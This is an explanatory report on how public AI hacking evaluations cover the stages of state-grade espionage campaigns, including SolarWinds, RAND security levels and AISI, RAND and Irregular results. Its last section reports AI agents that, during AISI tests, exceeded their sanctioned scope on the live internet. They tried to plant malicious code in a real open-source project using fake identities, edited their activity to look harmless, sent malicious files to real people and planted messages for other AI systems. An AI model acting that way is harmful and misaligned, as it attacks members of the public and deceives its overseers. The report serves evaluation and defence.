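# What public AI results reveal about each stage of a state-grade cyber intrusion

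## What are the stages of a state-grade intrusion campaign?

A computer intrusion is unauthorized entry into someone else's systems or accounts. Most intrusions are quick and opportunistic, such as when a criminal tries stolen passwords on thousands of sites and gets into whichever accounts they open. Intelligence services instead pick a target because it holds something they want, and they keep trying until they get it, for years if necessary. The whole operation, from choosing the target to removing the data, is called a campaign. Security specialists call the groups that run such campaigns advanced persistent threats, or APTs.

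An espionage campaign has seven stages: reconnaissance, initial access, exploitation, lateral movement, persistence, operational security and exfiltration. AI systems can now find software flaws and attack simulated networks, and public results show how well they do it. What those results imply about a campaign depends on which stages they cover.

### What each stage demands

| Stage | What the attacker must achieve | What counts as failure | Rough time |
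|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn who works at the target, which software and suppliers it uses, and where the wanted data sits | A plan based on a wrong picture, or probing that alerts the target | Weeks to months, with more after each new foothold |
| Initial access | Gain a first foothold inside the target's systems or accounts | No foothold, or one that the defenders close before it is of use | Minutes to carry out, weeks or months to prepare and retry |
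| Exploitation | Turn a weakness into the power to run commands or use rights that the owner never granted | The attack does nothing, crashes the system or yields no useful rights | Seconds to run, days to months to find and prepare |
| Lateral movement | Go from the first machine or account to others, gaining privileges on the way, until the objective is in reach | The intruder stays stuck where there is nothing of value | Hours to months |
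| Persistence | Keep access through restarts, password changes and clean-ups | Access ends before the work does | Minutes to set up, then months or years to maintain |
| Operational security | Avoid detection during the operation and attribution after it | Defenders notice in time to act, or investigators later name the culprit | The whole campaign and afterwards |
| Exfiltration | Move the stolen data out of the target's network | The data stays inside, arrives unusable or sets off an alarm on the way | Minutes for documents, days to months for very large files |

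The times are order-of-magnitude estimates. They also combine preparation with execution, which can differ enormously in length. An exploit that took a team three months to build may run in a second.

Initial access and exploitation overlap. A flaw in an internet-facing server can provide both at once, but a stolen password gives access without exploitation. The intruder may then need a software flaw only later, to gain more rights on a machine already reached. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how AI developers could protect their most valuable files, sets a sensible bar for success at these stages. It does not count running code on a random company device without useful permissions, because that brings the attacker no closer to the data.

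Persistence is also easy to confuse with the break-in that precedes it. In early 2021, attackers whom the White House linked to China's Ministry of State Security broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers using several zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed). According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the attackers then installed small remote-control programs on the servers. Those programs kept working after the servers' owners had patched the original flaws.

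The stages therefore don't strictly follow the table's order. Operational security constrains every other stage, because a careless step in any of them can expose the whole campaign. Reconnaissance starts again as soon as the intruder is inside, since most of the internal network wasn't visible from outside. Lateral movement happens repeatedly, and each hop often involves another round of exploitation. An intruder who loses a foothold goes back to an earlier stage and tries something else.

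### The Cyber Kill Chain and ATT&CK

The best-known way to divide an intrusion into stages is the Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) lists its seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization (packing malicious code into something deliverable), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (opening a channel back to the attacker) and actions on objectives. The first six lead up to control of the first machine. Moving through the network and removing data both fall into the last phase, and staying hidden has no phase of its own. This division suited a company that wanted to stop intruders early, but it is too coarse for judging AI systems, whose results on one compromised machine and on a whole network may differ greatly.

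The paper's main argument is that an intruder must get through every phase, so one working defence at any phase stops the intrusion. This directly affects how to read evidence about single stages. The paper's example is a campaign of three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and, in doing so, discovered that the package contained a new zero-day. In March the attackers returned with the same exploit, repackaged and sent by a new route that the December defences missed. By June the defenders had protections at several phases. At least one defence held each time, so the attackers gained nothing from a working zero-day.

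This example comes from a defender, and defenders can only count the attempts they notice. The same people also came back twice, which shows that a campaign can continue after an attempt fails.

The other common reference is ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' observed behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Its top-level categories are tactics, which MITRE describes as the "why" of an action, such as getting into a network or keeping a foothold there. The current version for ordinary corporate networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* of October 2026. ATT&CK is much more detailed than the seven stages. For instance, it has separate tactics for gaining higher privileges and stealing credentials, while the seven stages count both as lateral movement when they help an intruder get further into the network. In April 2026, according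 to MITRE's *Updates* of that month, the old tactic of Defense Evasion was split into Stealth, which covers avoiding detection, and Defense Impairment, which covers disabling defences. These take different skills, and an intruder may have only one of them.

### The SolarWinds operation

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, software that large organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. Between 2019 and 2020, intruders hid a backdoor (a program that gives an outsider remote access) in genuine Orion updates, which customers then installed. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The intruders broke into the supplier first and then, through it, into many of its customers, so several stages of the campaign occurred twice.

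During *reconnaissance*, the attackers decided to target a supplier, SolarWinds, and the rest of the campaign depended on that choice. GAO notes that the company's Orion software was widely used across the federal government. Orion is a network management tool, so it connects to much of the network it manages. The start date is less certain. SolarWinds' early account began the timeline in September 2019, with the first suspicious activity its investigators had found. GAO, citing the company's chief executive, later dated the breach to "as early as January 2019". January is probably the better date, since investigators tend to find older traces as they keep looking, and it adds eight months to the campaign.

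Attackers gained *initial access* to SolarWinds' development environment on September 4, 2019, according to a company statement reported by Krebs on Security (2021). They gained initial access to customers months later through a compromised update, which SolarWinds estimated nearly 18,000 customers received.

At SolarWinds, *exploitation* meant subverting the process that turns source code into a finished product. The intruders wrote a tool solely for this purpose, which investigators named Sunspot, and tested it first. An Orion release from October 2019 carried their test code, and the trial insertions continued into November, according to TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019*. The intruders began inserting the real backdoor, Sunburst, into Orion builds on February 20, 2020. They exploited customers' trust in SolarWinds to run their code on customers' systems,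 so they needed no software flaw there.

*Lateral movement* followed at the minority of customers that the SVR cared about. The intruders had at least one more tool for work after entry, Teardrop, which brought the malware count to three, according to CrowdStrike figures reported by Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2021 the White House said the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, well under one percent of the organisations that had received the backdoor. The SVR could have compromised many more but chose not to, presumably because every extra victim was another chance of discovery.

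*Persistence* took almost no extra work, because the backdoor was part of software that the victims wanted to keep. SolarWinds learned of it on December 12, 2020, 296 days after the first tainted build. The same group may have persisted longer elsewhere. DomainTools cites the security firm Volexity as saying that the group stayed "undetected for several years" in some victims' networks.

*Operational security* shaped all of this. According to Krebs on Security, the intruders did the trial run to find out whether inserting code would set off alarms or alert Orion's developers. Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) reports that CrowdStrike found further precautions to keep the developers from noticing. The intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020, six months before anybody raised the alarm. They stayed hidden for at least fifteen months, and Russia already had the intelligence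 by the time the US government named the SVR as responsible.

*Exfiltration* is the least certain stage. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in December 2020 that the intruders had targeted the email of key personnel, including the IT and incident-response staff who would investigate them. There may never be a full list of what they took. GAO found that agencies had preserved their data to varying degrees, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

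The government responded quickly once it knew of the intrusion. CISA issued an emergency directive on December 13 and the White House activated a coordination group on December 16, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The attackers had already worked undisturbed for more than a year, which shows how much depends on when an intrusion is detected.

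### What makes an attacker state-grade

An attacker is state-grade when it has the staff, money, time, intelligence support and legal cover of a leading national cyber agency. In 2024, RAND put some numbers on this idea by defining five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces the definitions. Each describes an operation roughly as capable as the following, or less capable.

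| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
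| OC4, standard operation by a leading institution | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5, top-priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades |

"State-grade" means OC4 or OC5, two levels that are far apart. The top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. The SolarWinds campaign's length and its attribution to the SVR fit at least OC4, but its budget and headcount are not public, so a more precise classification would be a guess.

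The budgets need careful interpretation because states reuse their tools. RAND warns that one more attack can cost far less than building the capability from nothing. The levels are also based on expert judgement. The 32 specialists RAND interviewed agreed much more about what is feasible for OC1 to OC3 than for OC4 and OC5. Many of the national-security experts among them said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Published cases, including SolarWinds, are therefore a biased sample, probably skewed towards operations that went wrong.

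Much of what a state brings to an intrusion is human or physical rather than software. RAND's list of 38 ways to advance the theft of an AI model includes bribery, extortion, getting one's own candidate hired, tapping cables, planting devices, reading a machine's stray electromagnetic emissions and armed break-in. RAND rates eight of the 38 as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about the theft of research ideas, rather than models, ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as the most serious category.

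These resources change how a campaign runs. A bribed administrator can replace reconnaissance, initial access and most of the lateral movement, and an intercepted phone call may reveal that the defenders have noticed something. Software tests, such as security puzzles and simulated networks, don't include employees to recruit or cables to tap. They also don't reward the kind of patience the SVR showed when it finished its trial insertions in November 2019 and waited until February to use what it had learned. An AI system with perfect scores on these tests would therefore have matched only one department of an intelligence service.

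### What "hardened" can mean

Hardened targets, which have strong, maintained security controls, vary widely. One example is an AI developer guarding its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Frontier models' weights can reach terabytes, and they are hard to isolate because paying customers need the model to be online.

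RAND pairs its five attacker levels with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each intended to stop operations at the attacker level with the same number. At SL1, the developer patches its software fairly often, requires a second proof of identity at login, runs commercial security products and has basic incident response. RAND considers this insufficient against all but the most trivial attackers, though many people would call such a network hardened. SL2 applies standard best practice without gaps and keeps qualified security staff available at all times. At SL3, the defenders assume that someone already has unauthorized access, so they reduce the number of people who can reach the weights, watch sensitive activity continuously, set decoys and maintain two independent layers of security. SL4 has four layers, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and a security team with experience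 of intelligence agencies. SL5 has eight layers and a completely isolated network.

Whether a network is actively defended matters as much as how many security controls it has. A fully patched network that nobody watches may resist exploitation well, but an intruder who gets in needs almost no operational security. An active defender, meaning a person or AI system that looks for intrusions and responds while they are under way, makes operational security necessary.

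In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry group, aims to make the level attainable by 2028 or 2029. Its measures address nearly every stage of a campaign. The network has no connection to the outside, which removes the usual routes to initial access. Systems that handle the weights sit in separate enclaves and run only approved, signed code, which obstructs exploitation and lateral movement. Vetting and two-person rules address the risk of a bribed insider. If everything else fails, a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth slows the theft. At an illustrative one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about 93 days to leave.

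Sources differ on whether a private company can do all this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only governments have the necessary authorities and capabilities, while Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting of staff could suffice. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

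## What kinds of public test exist, and which stages does each one cover?

Public evidence about AI and hacking comes in seven main kinds, each covering a different part of a campaign. A model's score also depends on what the model starts with, what it has to produce, who opposes it and what ends the run.

| Kind of evidence | What the system starts with | What it must produce | Who opposes it | What ends the run |
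|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag (CTF) task | A self-contained security puzzle, a goal and some tools | A hidden string, the "flag" | Usually nobody | The flag, or a spent budget |
| Vulnerability benchmark | Software with flaws that the testers already know | The flaw's location, or a working demonstration | Nobody | A passed check, or a spent budget |
| Search for flaws in real software | The code of a product in use | A flaw that nobody has reported | Nobody, though the maker may have removed the easy flaws | The searchers' decision to stop |
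| Cyber range | Access to a simulated network | Steps towards an objective inside it | Usually nobody | The objective, or a spent budget |
| Human uplift study | People, some with AI and some without | Completed challenges | Usually nobody | A time limit |
| Test on a live organisation | Permission to attack real systems or a close copy | Weaknesses or access | The organisation's own defences | The end of the agreed period |
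| Incident report | Whatever a real attacker had | Whatever the attacker wanted | Real defenders | Discovery, or the attacker's departure |

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks are cheap to run and easy to score, so researchers use them most. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of 71 CTF tasks at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Each model gets five attempts per task and can use up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

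In contests between people, teams compete against each other and a time limit. Anthropic entered its model Claude in an invitation-only contest in June 2025. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. Today's models are much stronger, but the example shows how much a ranking can depend on when the run ends.

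Vulnerability benchmarks and searches for flaws in real software support different conclusions. A benchmark contains known flaws, so testers can count how many a model misses, but the model may have seen published flaws in its training data. A model can't have memorised a previously unreported flaw in real software, but nobody knows how many flaws remain, so even a long list of findings doesn't give a success rate. Most tests of both kinds stop before anyone uses the flaw against a particular organisation.

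Some automated contests do include opponents. Jamf's *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* describes a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Over nearly ten hours, DARPA scored the competing systems on how well they protected their machines, scanned for vulnerabilities and kept software working correctly.

Cyber ranges cover more of a campaign. AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines on four subnets, and an attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, so this is an assumed-breach test, which skips the stage of getting in. The range also has a planted path, meaning that its designers deliberately arranged a sequence of vulnerabilities that leads to the objective.

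Tests on live organisations use the organisation's own security controls rather than ones designed as a puzzle. AISI ran several models against its staging environment, a trial copy of its systems with the same detection and defences as the real ones. All the models found weaknesses worth fixing. The organisation agrees to such a test and can set limits that a real intruder would ignore.

Incident reports cover real attacks, carried out without the target's permission. Some are very detailed. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes how researchers at OALABS recovered over 1,000 AI agent sessions from a server the attacker had used, so they could read his instructions as well as see the results. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a policy analysis, divides a real AI-assisted campaign into stages. However, incidents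 have no control group, and the published ones are a biased sample.

### Tasks, paths and campaigns

In *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, sorts tests into three nested levels by how much of an attack they contain.

- A **task-level** test checks one skill, such as writing a piece of code. It leaves out sequencing and adaptation, so the model never has to decide what to do next or cope with its own earlier mistakes.
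- A **path-level** test is a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to an objective and what each step requires. It tests planning and memory over a long run, but it leaves out the rest of the operation.
- A **campaign-level** test simulates a full attack with several possible routes, obstacles and uncertainty. Irregular's main reservations here are about building the test, which is complex, and about contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the answers in training.

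Irregular acknowledges that a campaign-level simulation can't fully reproduce the complexity, defensive behaviour or human factors of a working organisation. Its benchmark also measures the build-up of small errors only coarsely and doesn't yet thoroughly cover several AI agents working together.

Unlike most ranges, CyScenarioBench has monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in how alert they are to manipulation. Irregular keeps the scenarios private to stop models from memorising them, so outsiders can't check how realistic the monitoring is.

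The case for the higher levels is that models can fail between steps. Irregular says a model may do well on reconnaissance, exploitation and privilege escalation separately and still fail to chain them. This example suggests that task scores overstate what a model can do, although Irregular concludes that task-only tests underestimate the risk. *Introducing SOLVE+* explains that Irregular has since extended its difficulty ratings from single tasks to whole scenarios.

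### Google DeepMind's framework

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) chose what to test based on what attacks cost. They argue that complex attacks have been limited to well-funded groups because they require slow, specialised work. If AI makes that work cheap, more people can carry out such attacks, so tests should concentrate on the expensive phases.

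The Google DeepMind team began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. The paper describes this dataset as activity on Google's own Gemini models by known APT groups from more than 20 countries, so the dataset may miss groups that used other models or that Google failed to recognise.

From these and other incident records the team chose seven attack types, or archetypes:

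- phishing
- malware
- denial of service (overwhelming a system so that it stops working)
- man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting traffic between two parties)
- SQL injection (passing commands to a website's database)
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting (getting a website to run hostile code in its visitors' browsers)

The criteria were how common each type of attack is, how much harm it does and how much AI might help. The chosen types only partly match espionage, because denial of service doesn't steal information and several of the others cover only one or two stages of a campaign.

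To find the phases that take the most resources, the team studied records of real breaches and asked ten of Google's offensive-security experts to assess 13 major attacks, including SolarWinds. For each phase, the experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a security expert of median skill at Google would need without AI. The team called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

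The phases follow the Cyber Kill Chain. Weaponization accounted for the largest share of the total cost, at 36% on average, and was a bottleneck in nine attacks. Reconnaissance accounted for 19% and actions on objectives for 18%. Exploitation accounted for about 10%, although some exploit preparation probably falls under weaponization. Delivery, command and control, and installation each accounted for less.

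Including SolarWinds raises the average cost of actions on objectives, the phase that includes moving through the network and removing data, from $16,500 to $525,000. The estimates are rough because only one or two experts costed each attack, but they suggest that the late stages can cost far more in a state campaign than in other attacks. Most public tests end before these late stages.

The team then selected 50 unpublished challenges from the testing company Pattern Labs. Some involved finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and others involved evading detection or attacking simulated networks. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50, a score that is now out of date. It did best on operational security (40%) and worst on exploiting vulnerabilities (6%). The researchers suggest that the operational-security tasks depended less on long sequences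 of exact syntax, so the gap may have had little to do with skill at stealth.

The paper twice lists the areas that earlier evaluations neglected, and the lists differ. The introduction lists reconnaissance, evasion and persistence. The conclusion lists evasion, detection avoidance, obfuscation (disguising code or activity) and persistence, and separately mentions reconnaissance as important to assess. The shorter *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) names only evasion and persistence. The new challenges help test evasion, at least in short tasks. Persistence is harder to cover, because a run of 30 commands can't show whether an intruder would keep access for months.

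### RAND's trial with people and its retest with agents

Uplift is the difference between what an operator achieves with AI and without it, so measuring it requires a comparison group. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Novices and more technical participants attempted three attack chains, which involved network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

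Most of the estimated effects on completion were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions, which the researchers interpret as AI helping them get started rather than improving their performance throughout. Safeguards also reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

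The results changed when RAND gave the same challenges to AI agents instead of people. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run commands itself, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

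In the retest, RAND inferred what novices could do from how little the agent needed from its operator, rather than running a second trial with novices. That inference is fairly strong for these challenges, because the agent left almost nothing for a person to do. It is weaker for a real operation, where the novice must also choose a target and avoid getting caught. The retest also used both newer models and agents instead of chatbots, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

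RAND also saw one model take advantage of progress that a different model had already made. RAND considers this a danger for organisations that clean up only partly after an attack. It may also inflate test results if nobody resets the environment between runs.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that CTFs may be close to saturation and that passive, vulnerable ranges may soon follow. They want tests with active defenders, although these cost much more to build and the result depends on how good the defenders are. Beating an inexperienced security team would be weak evidence that an AI could breach a hardened target with continuous monitoring, decoys and several independent layers of security. The researchers add that tests of attack alone don't measure how much AI helps defenders.

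### Conditions that raise or lower the scores

A planted path guarantees that the target can be beaten. A real attacker may spend weeks on a well-patched network without knowing whether any route exists, and has to decide when to give up and try something else. Clear directions also help a model. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, written with Wiz Research, reports that agents were generally highly proficient on directed tasks, which it contrasts with a more realistic approach that gives them less direction.

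The lack of defenders probably inflates results more. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that models are not penalized for actions that would set off alerts.

This lets the model retry without penalty. In AISI's cyber tests the model also learns whether it has completed the task, but this may help less than expected. McFadyen and colleagues tested such feedback outside cybersecurity. On an exam of expert knowledge, repeated submissions raised the score by 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without. On command-line tasks, feedback made no significant difference to eventual success. Hacking is probably closer to the command-line tasks, because an agent can often see for itself whether an exploit has worked. The lack of a penalty for failed attempts is a bigger distortion, because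 at a monitored company one of them might bring in the incident-response team.

Selective reporting can raise scores further. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber et al., 2026) tested lateral movement from an assumed breach and published only the best run for each configuration. It describes the figures as upper bounds.

The experiment also shows that tests without human steering can understate what a skilled team could do. In the simpler of two scenarios, three models completed all nine steps of an expert's plan. When they planned for themselves, the same models completed 16 of 20, 5 of 20 and 2 of 10 tasks on their own lists. The comparison is inexact because the lists differ, and one weaker model did slightly better with its own plan. Still, a state-grade attacker would have experts to write the plans.

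Token limits also lower scores. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, which a state could easily afford. According to The Decoder, AISI also found that agents need millions of tokens for a task that takes a human expert an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. AISI's ranges allow 100 million tokens, so if that relationship holds, an agent would run out well before completing a week's worth of expert work.

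AISI sometimes sets a low token limit deliberately. To measure the trend in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task and used a simple scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). AISI says this understates what models can do but lets it compare them over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate the trend.

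This is why AISI treats its results as a "lower bound", as McFadyen and colleagues put it. The researchers used simple, general methods and didn't try to get the most out of each model. At the largest budgets, all ten models were still improving on the CTF tasks, and three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were still improving on it.

A test result sets a floor on a model's ability only under the conditions tested. More tokens would probably raise a model's score on an undefended network, but defenders could lower it, and nobody can tell which effect is larger without measuring both. AISI appropriately limits its claim about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks, which it says the model is "at least capable" of attacking once it has access. AISI says it can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

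### Coverage of the seven stages

In the table below, "tested" means that a typical test of that kind requires the system to carry out the stage and records whether it succeeded. "Partly tested" means that only some tests of that kind include the stage, or that they simplify it heavily. For incident reports, the marks show how much of each stage investigators can usually reconstruct. All the marks are judgements based on published designs, and private tests may cover more. Exploitation has by far the best coverage, while persistence, operational security and exfiltration have no "tested" entry.

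| Kind of evidence | Reconnaissance | Initial access | Exploitation | Lateral movement | Persistence | Operational security | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF tasks | Partly tested | Partly tested | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Partly tested | Not tested |
| Vulnerability benchmarks | Not tested | Not tested | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
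| Searches in real software | Not tested | Not tested | Partly tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cyber ranges | Partly tested | Partly tested | Tested | Tested | Not tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |
| Human uplift studies | Partly tested | Partly tested | Tested | Partly tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tests on live organisations | Partly tested | Tested | Tested | Partly tested | Not tested | Partly tested | Not tested |
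| Incident reports | Tested | Tested | Tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |

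## What do public results show about reconnaissance and initial access?

Breaking into an organisation involves three tasks that tests often combine. The first is mapping exposed systems, such as servers and login pages that anyone on the internet can reach. The second is learning about people and suppliers, including who administers the network, whose software it runs and which outsiders the staff trust. The third is gaining a first foothold.

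Reconnaissance and initial access take different skills. Scanning programs could map exposed systems long before today's AI models existed. Learning about people and suppliers takes reading and judgement, and it can determine the outcome of a whole campaign, as when the SVR chose SolarWinds as its way into US government agencies. Gaining a foothold often depends on deceiving one particular person.

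There is little public evidence of how well AI systems can carry out reconnaissance or gain initial access against a well-defended organisation. The most informative case was an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that AISI was testing tried to deceive real people on the live internet and failed.

### How much a test leaves the attacker to find out

Irregular's scoring system for attack scenarios, SOLVE+, measures how much reconnaissance a test demands. The people who build a test score three things: how wide the search is, how hard the relevant facts are to find, and how hard it is to turn them into something usable. Irregular has published its guidelines for scoring the width of the search, which run from 0 to 10. The table paraphrases seven of the eleven levels.

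| Score | What the attacker must find out |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the test supplies the exact address and service to attack |
| 1 | One clear fact from one source |
| 3 | Facts from a few related sources in one environment, with a rough idea of what is needed |
| 5 | Facts from several kinds of source across more than one environment, with a known objective |
| 7 | Facts in layers, where each discovery opens a new area to search, such as a partner organisation's systems |
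| 9 | Facts about a target that removes public records, exposes few systems and may leave misleading traces |
| 10 | Nearly everything, about a target that actively works against reconnaissance and shows almost nothing at first |

At level 0, the test gives the attacker a correct picture of the target. By level 7 the attacker can't plan the whole search in advance, and by level 9 some of the evidence may be false. Irregular thinks level 9 would challenge experienced red teams, the specialists organisations hire to attack them as a test. The SolarWinds campaign would probably score at least 7, because the intruders had to understand a supplier before they could reach the supplier's customers.

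The scale measures difficulty for people, and Irregular acknowledges that it's subjective. An AI system can read thousands of pages quickly, so a wide search may be easier for it than the score suggests. Misleading evidence could be a bigger problem. Irregular's worked example scores a scenario rather than a model, so it doesn't test either possibility.

That example also shows how an attacker can avoid most of the reconnaissance. It is based on the published methods of APT29, the group linked to the SolarWinds operation. The attacker sends many targets malware that looks like a harmless document, and decides whether a victim is worth more effort only after someone opens it. This approach needs just one careless recipient anywhere, but an attacker who wants a particular organisation's data has far fewer people to try, and each failed attempt may put the rest on guard.

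AISI has published one result on gathering information about people. In April 2026 it described running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain a program) on its own research platform. AISI had taken some steps to remove identifying traces, but the agent still identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, according to AISI. The agent was already on AISI's machines, so this was the kind of reconnaissance that follows a foothold, when an intruder on an unfamiliar machine needs to work out much the same things. It is a single case with no success rate.

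### Why cyber ranges reveal little about getting in

Most cyber ranges give the model access to the network and tell it what to obtain, so it doesn't have to work out which organisation holds the data, which supplier might offer a way in or which employee to approach. On Irregular's scale, reconnaissance from outside the network would score close to 0, although mapping the inside could score much higher.

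In Zero Energy, AISI's most difficult range, the models begin on a machine with network access and no login details, and a configuration error put them further inside than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The simulated company has no real users, so a model had nobody to send a message to. AISI also ran the test with the internet off, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, so a model couldn't look up the company's staff.

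Starting inside the network makes sense because testers would learn almost nothing about the later stages if most runs failed at initial access. But readers are mistaken if they treat a completed range as a complete break-in. In a passage that Mathur quotes, AISI itself lists obtaining initial access among the things a real attacker would still have to do.

AISI plans to give the next version of Zero Energy two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. Comparing them would show how much of the models' success depends on where they start. Starting outside would still test only the technical side of gaining access, unless AISI also gives the company staff, suppliers and a public record for the model to search.

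### Tests with simulated employees

Social engineering means getting access by manipulating people. The most familiar form is phishing, in which a deceptive message gets its recipient to reveal a password or run a program. Irregular treats social engineering as a separate capability from reconnaissance. It covers researching the targeted person, inventing a pretext and setting up whatever makes it credible.

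Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests social engineering with simulated employees. The model may have to keep its story consistent over several exchanges, sometimes while posing as different people, and change its approach when an employee becomes suspicious. Other scenarios test reconnaissance more directly. In some, the model has to find login details in simulated meeting recordings. The model also has to search the simulated companies' websites and internal wikis systematically for leaked information.

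This covers much more of how an attacker gets in than most cyber ranges do, but the results depend on how closely the simulated employees resemble real ones. Irregular says it modelled their decisions on behaviour observed in security research. If the simulated employees are more trusting than the staff of a well-defended company, the scores will be too high. The published totals also combine different skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once. That total doesn't show how often the model had to deceive anyone or how often the deception worked.

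To measure AI's uplift in phishing, researchers would have to send AI-written messages to some real people and messages written by human experts to similar people, then compare the results. Those results would depend heavily on the recipients, since ordinary users may never have seen a targeted attack, while trained staff may report a suspicious message within minutes and warn everyone else. CyScenarioBench has neither real recipients nor a human-written comparison.

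Clicks would also be a poor measure of access, because they show how persuasive a message is, and access also depends on the target's defences. A stolen password may be useless if the target requires a second proof of identity at login and lets only approved devices connect. RAND's standard for a foothold, which excludes running code without useful permissions, makes sense here too.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

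To compare an existing cyber range with a new one, AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, and gave the agents access to the live internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

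In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. This would have been a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

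The agent also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. At least one member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. Agents planted instructions for other AI systems to pick up, and one left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts and materials it left behind.

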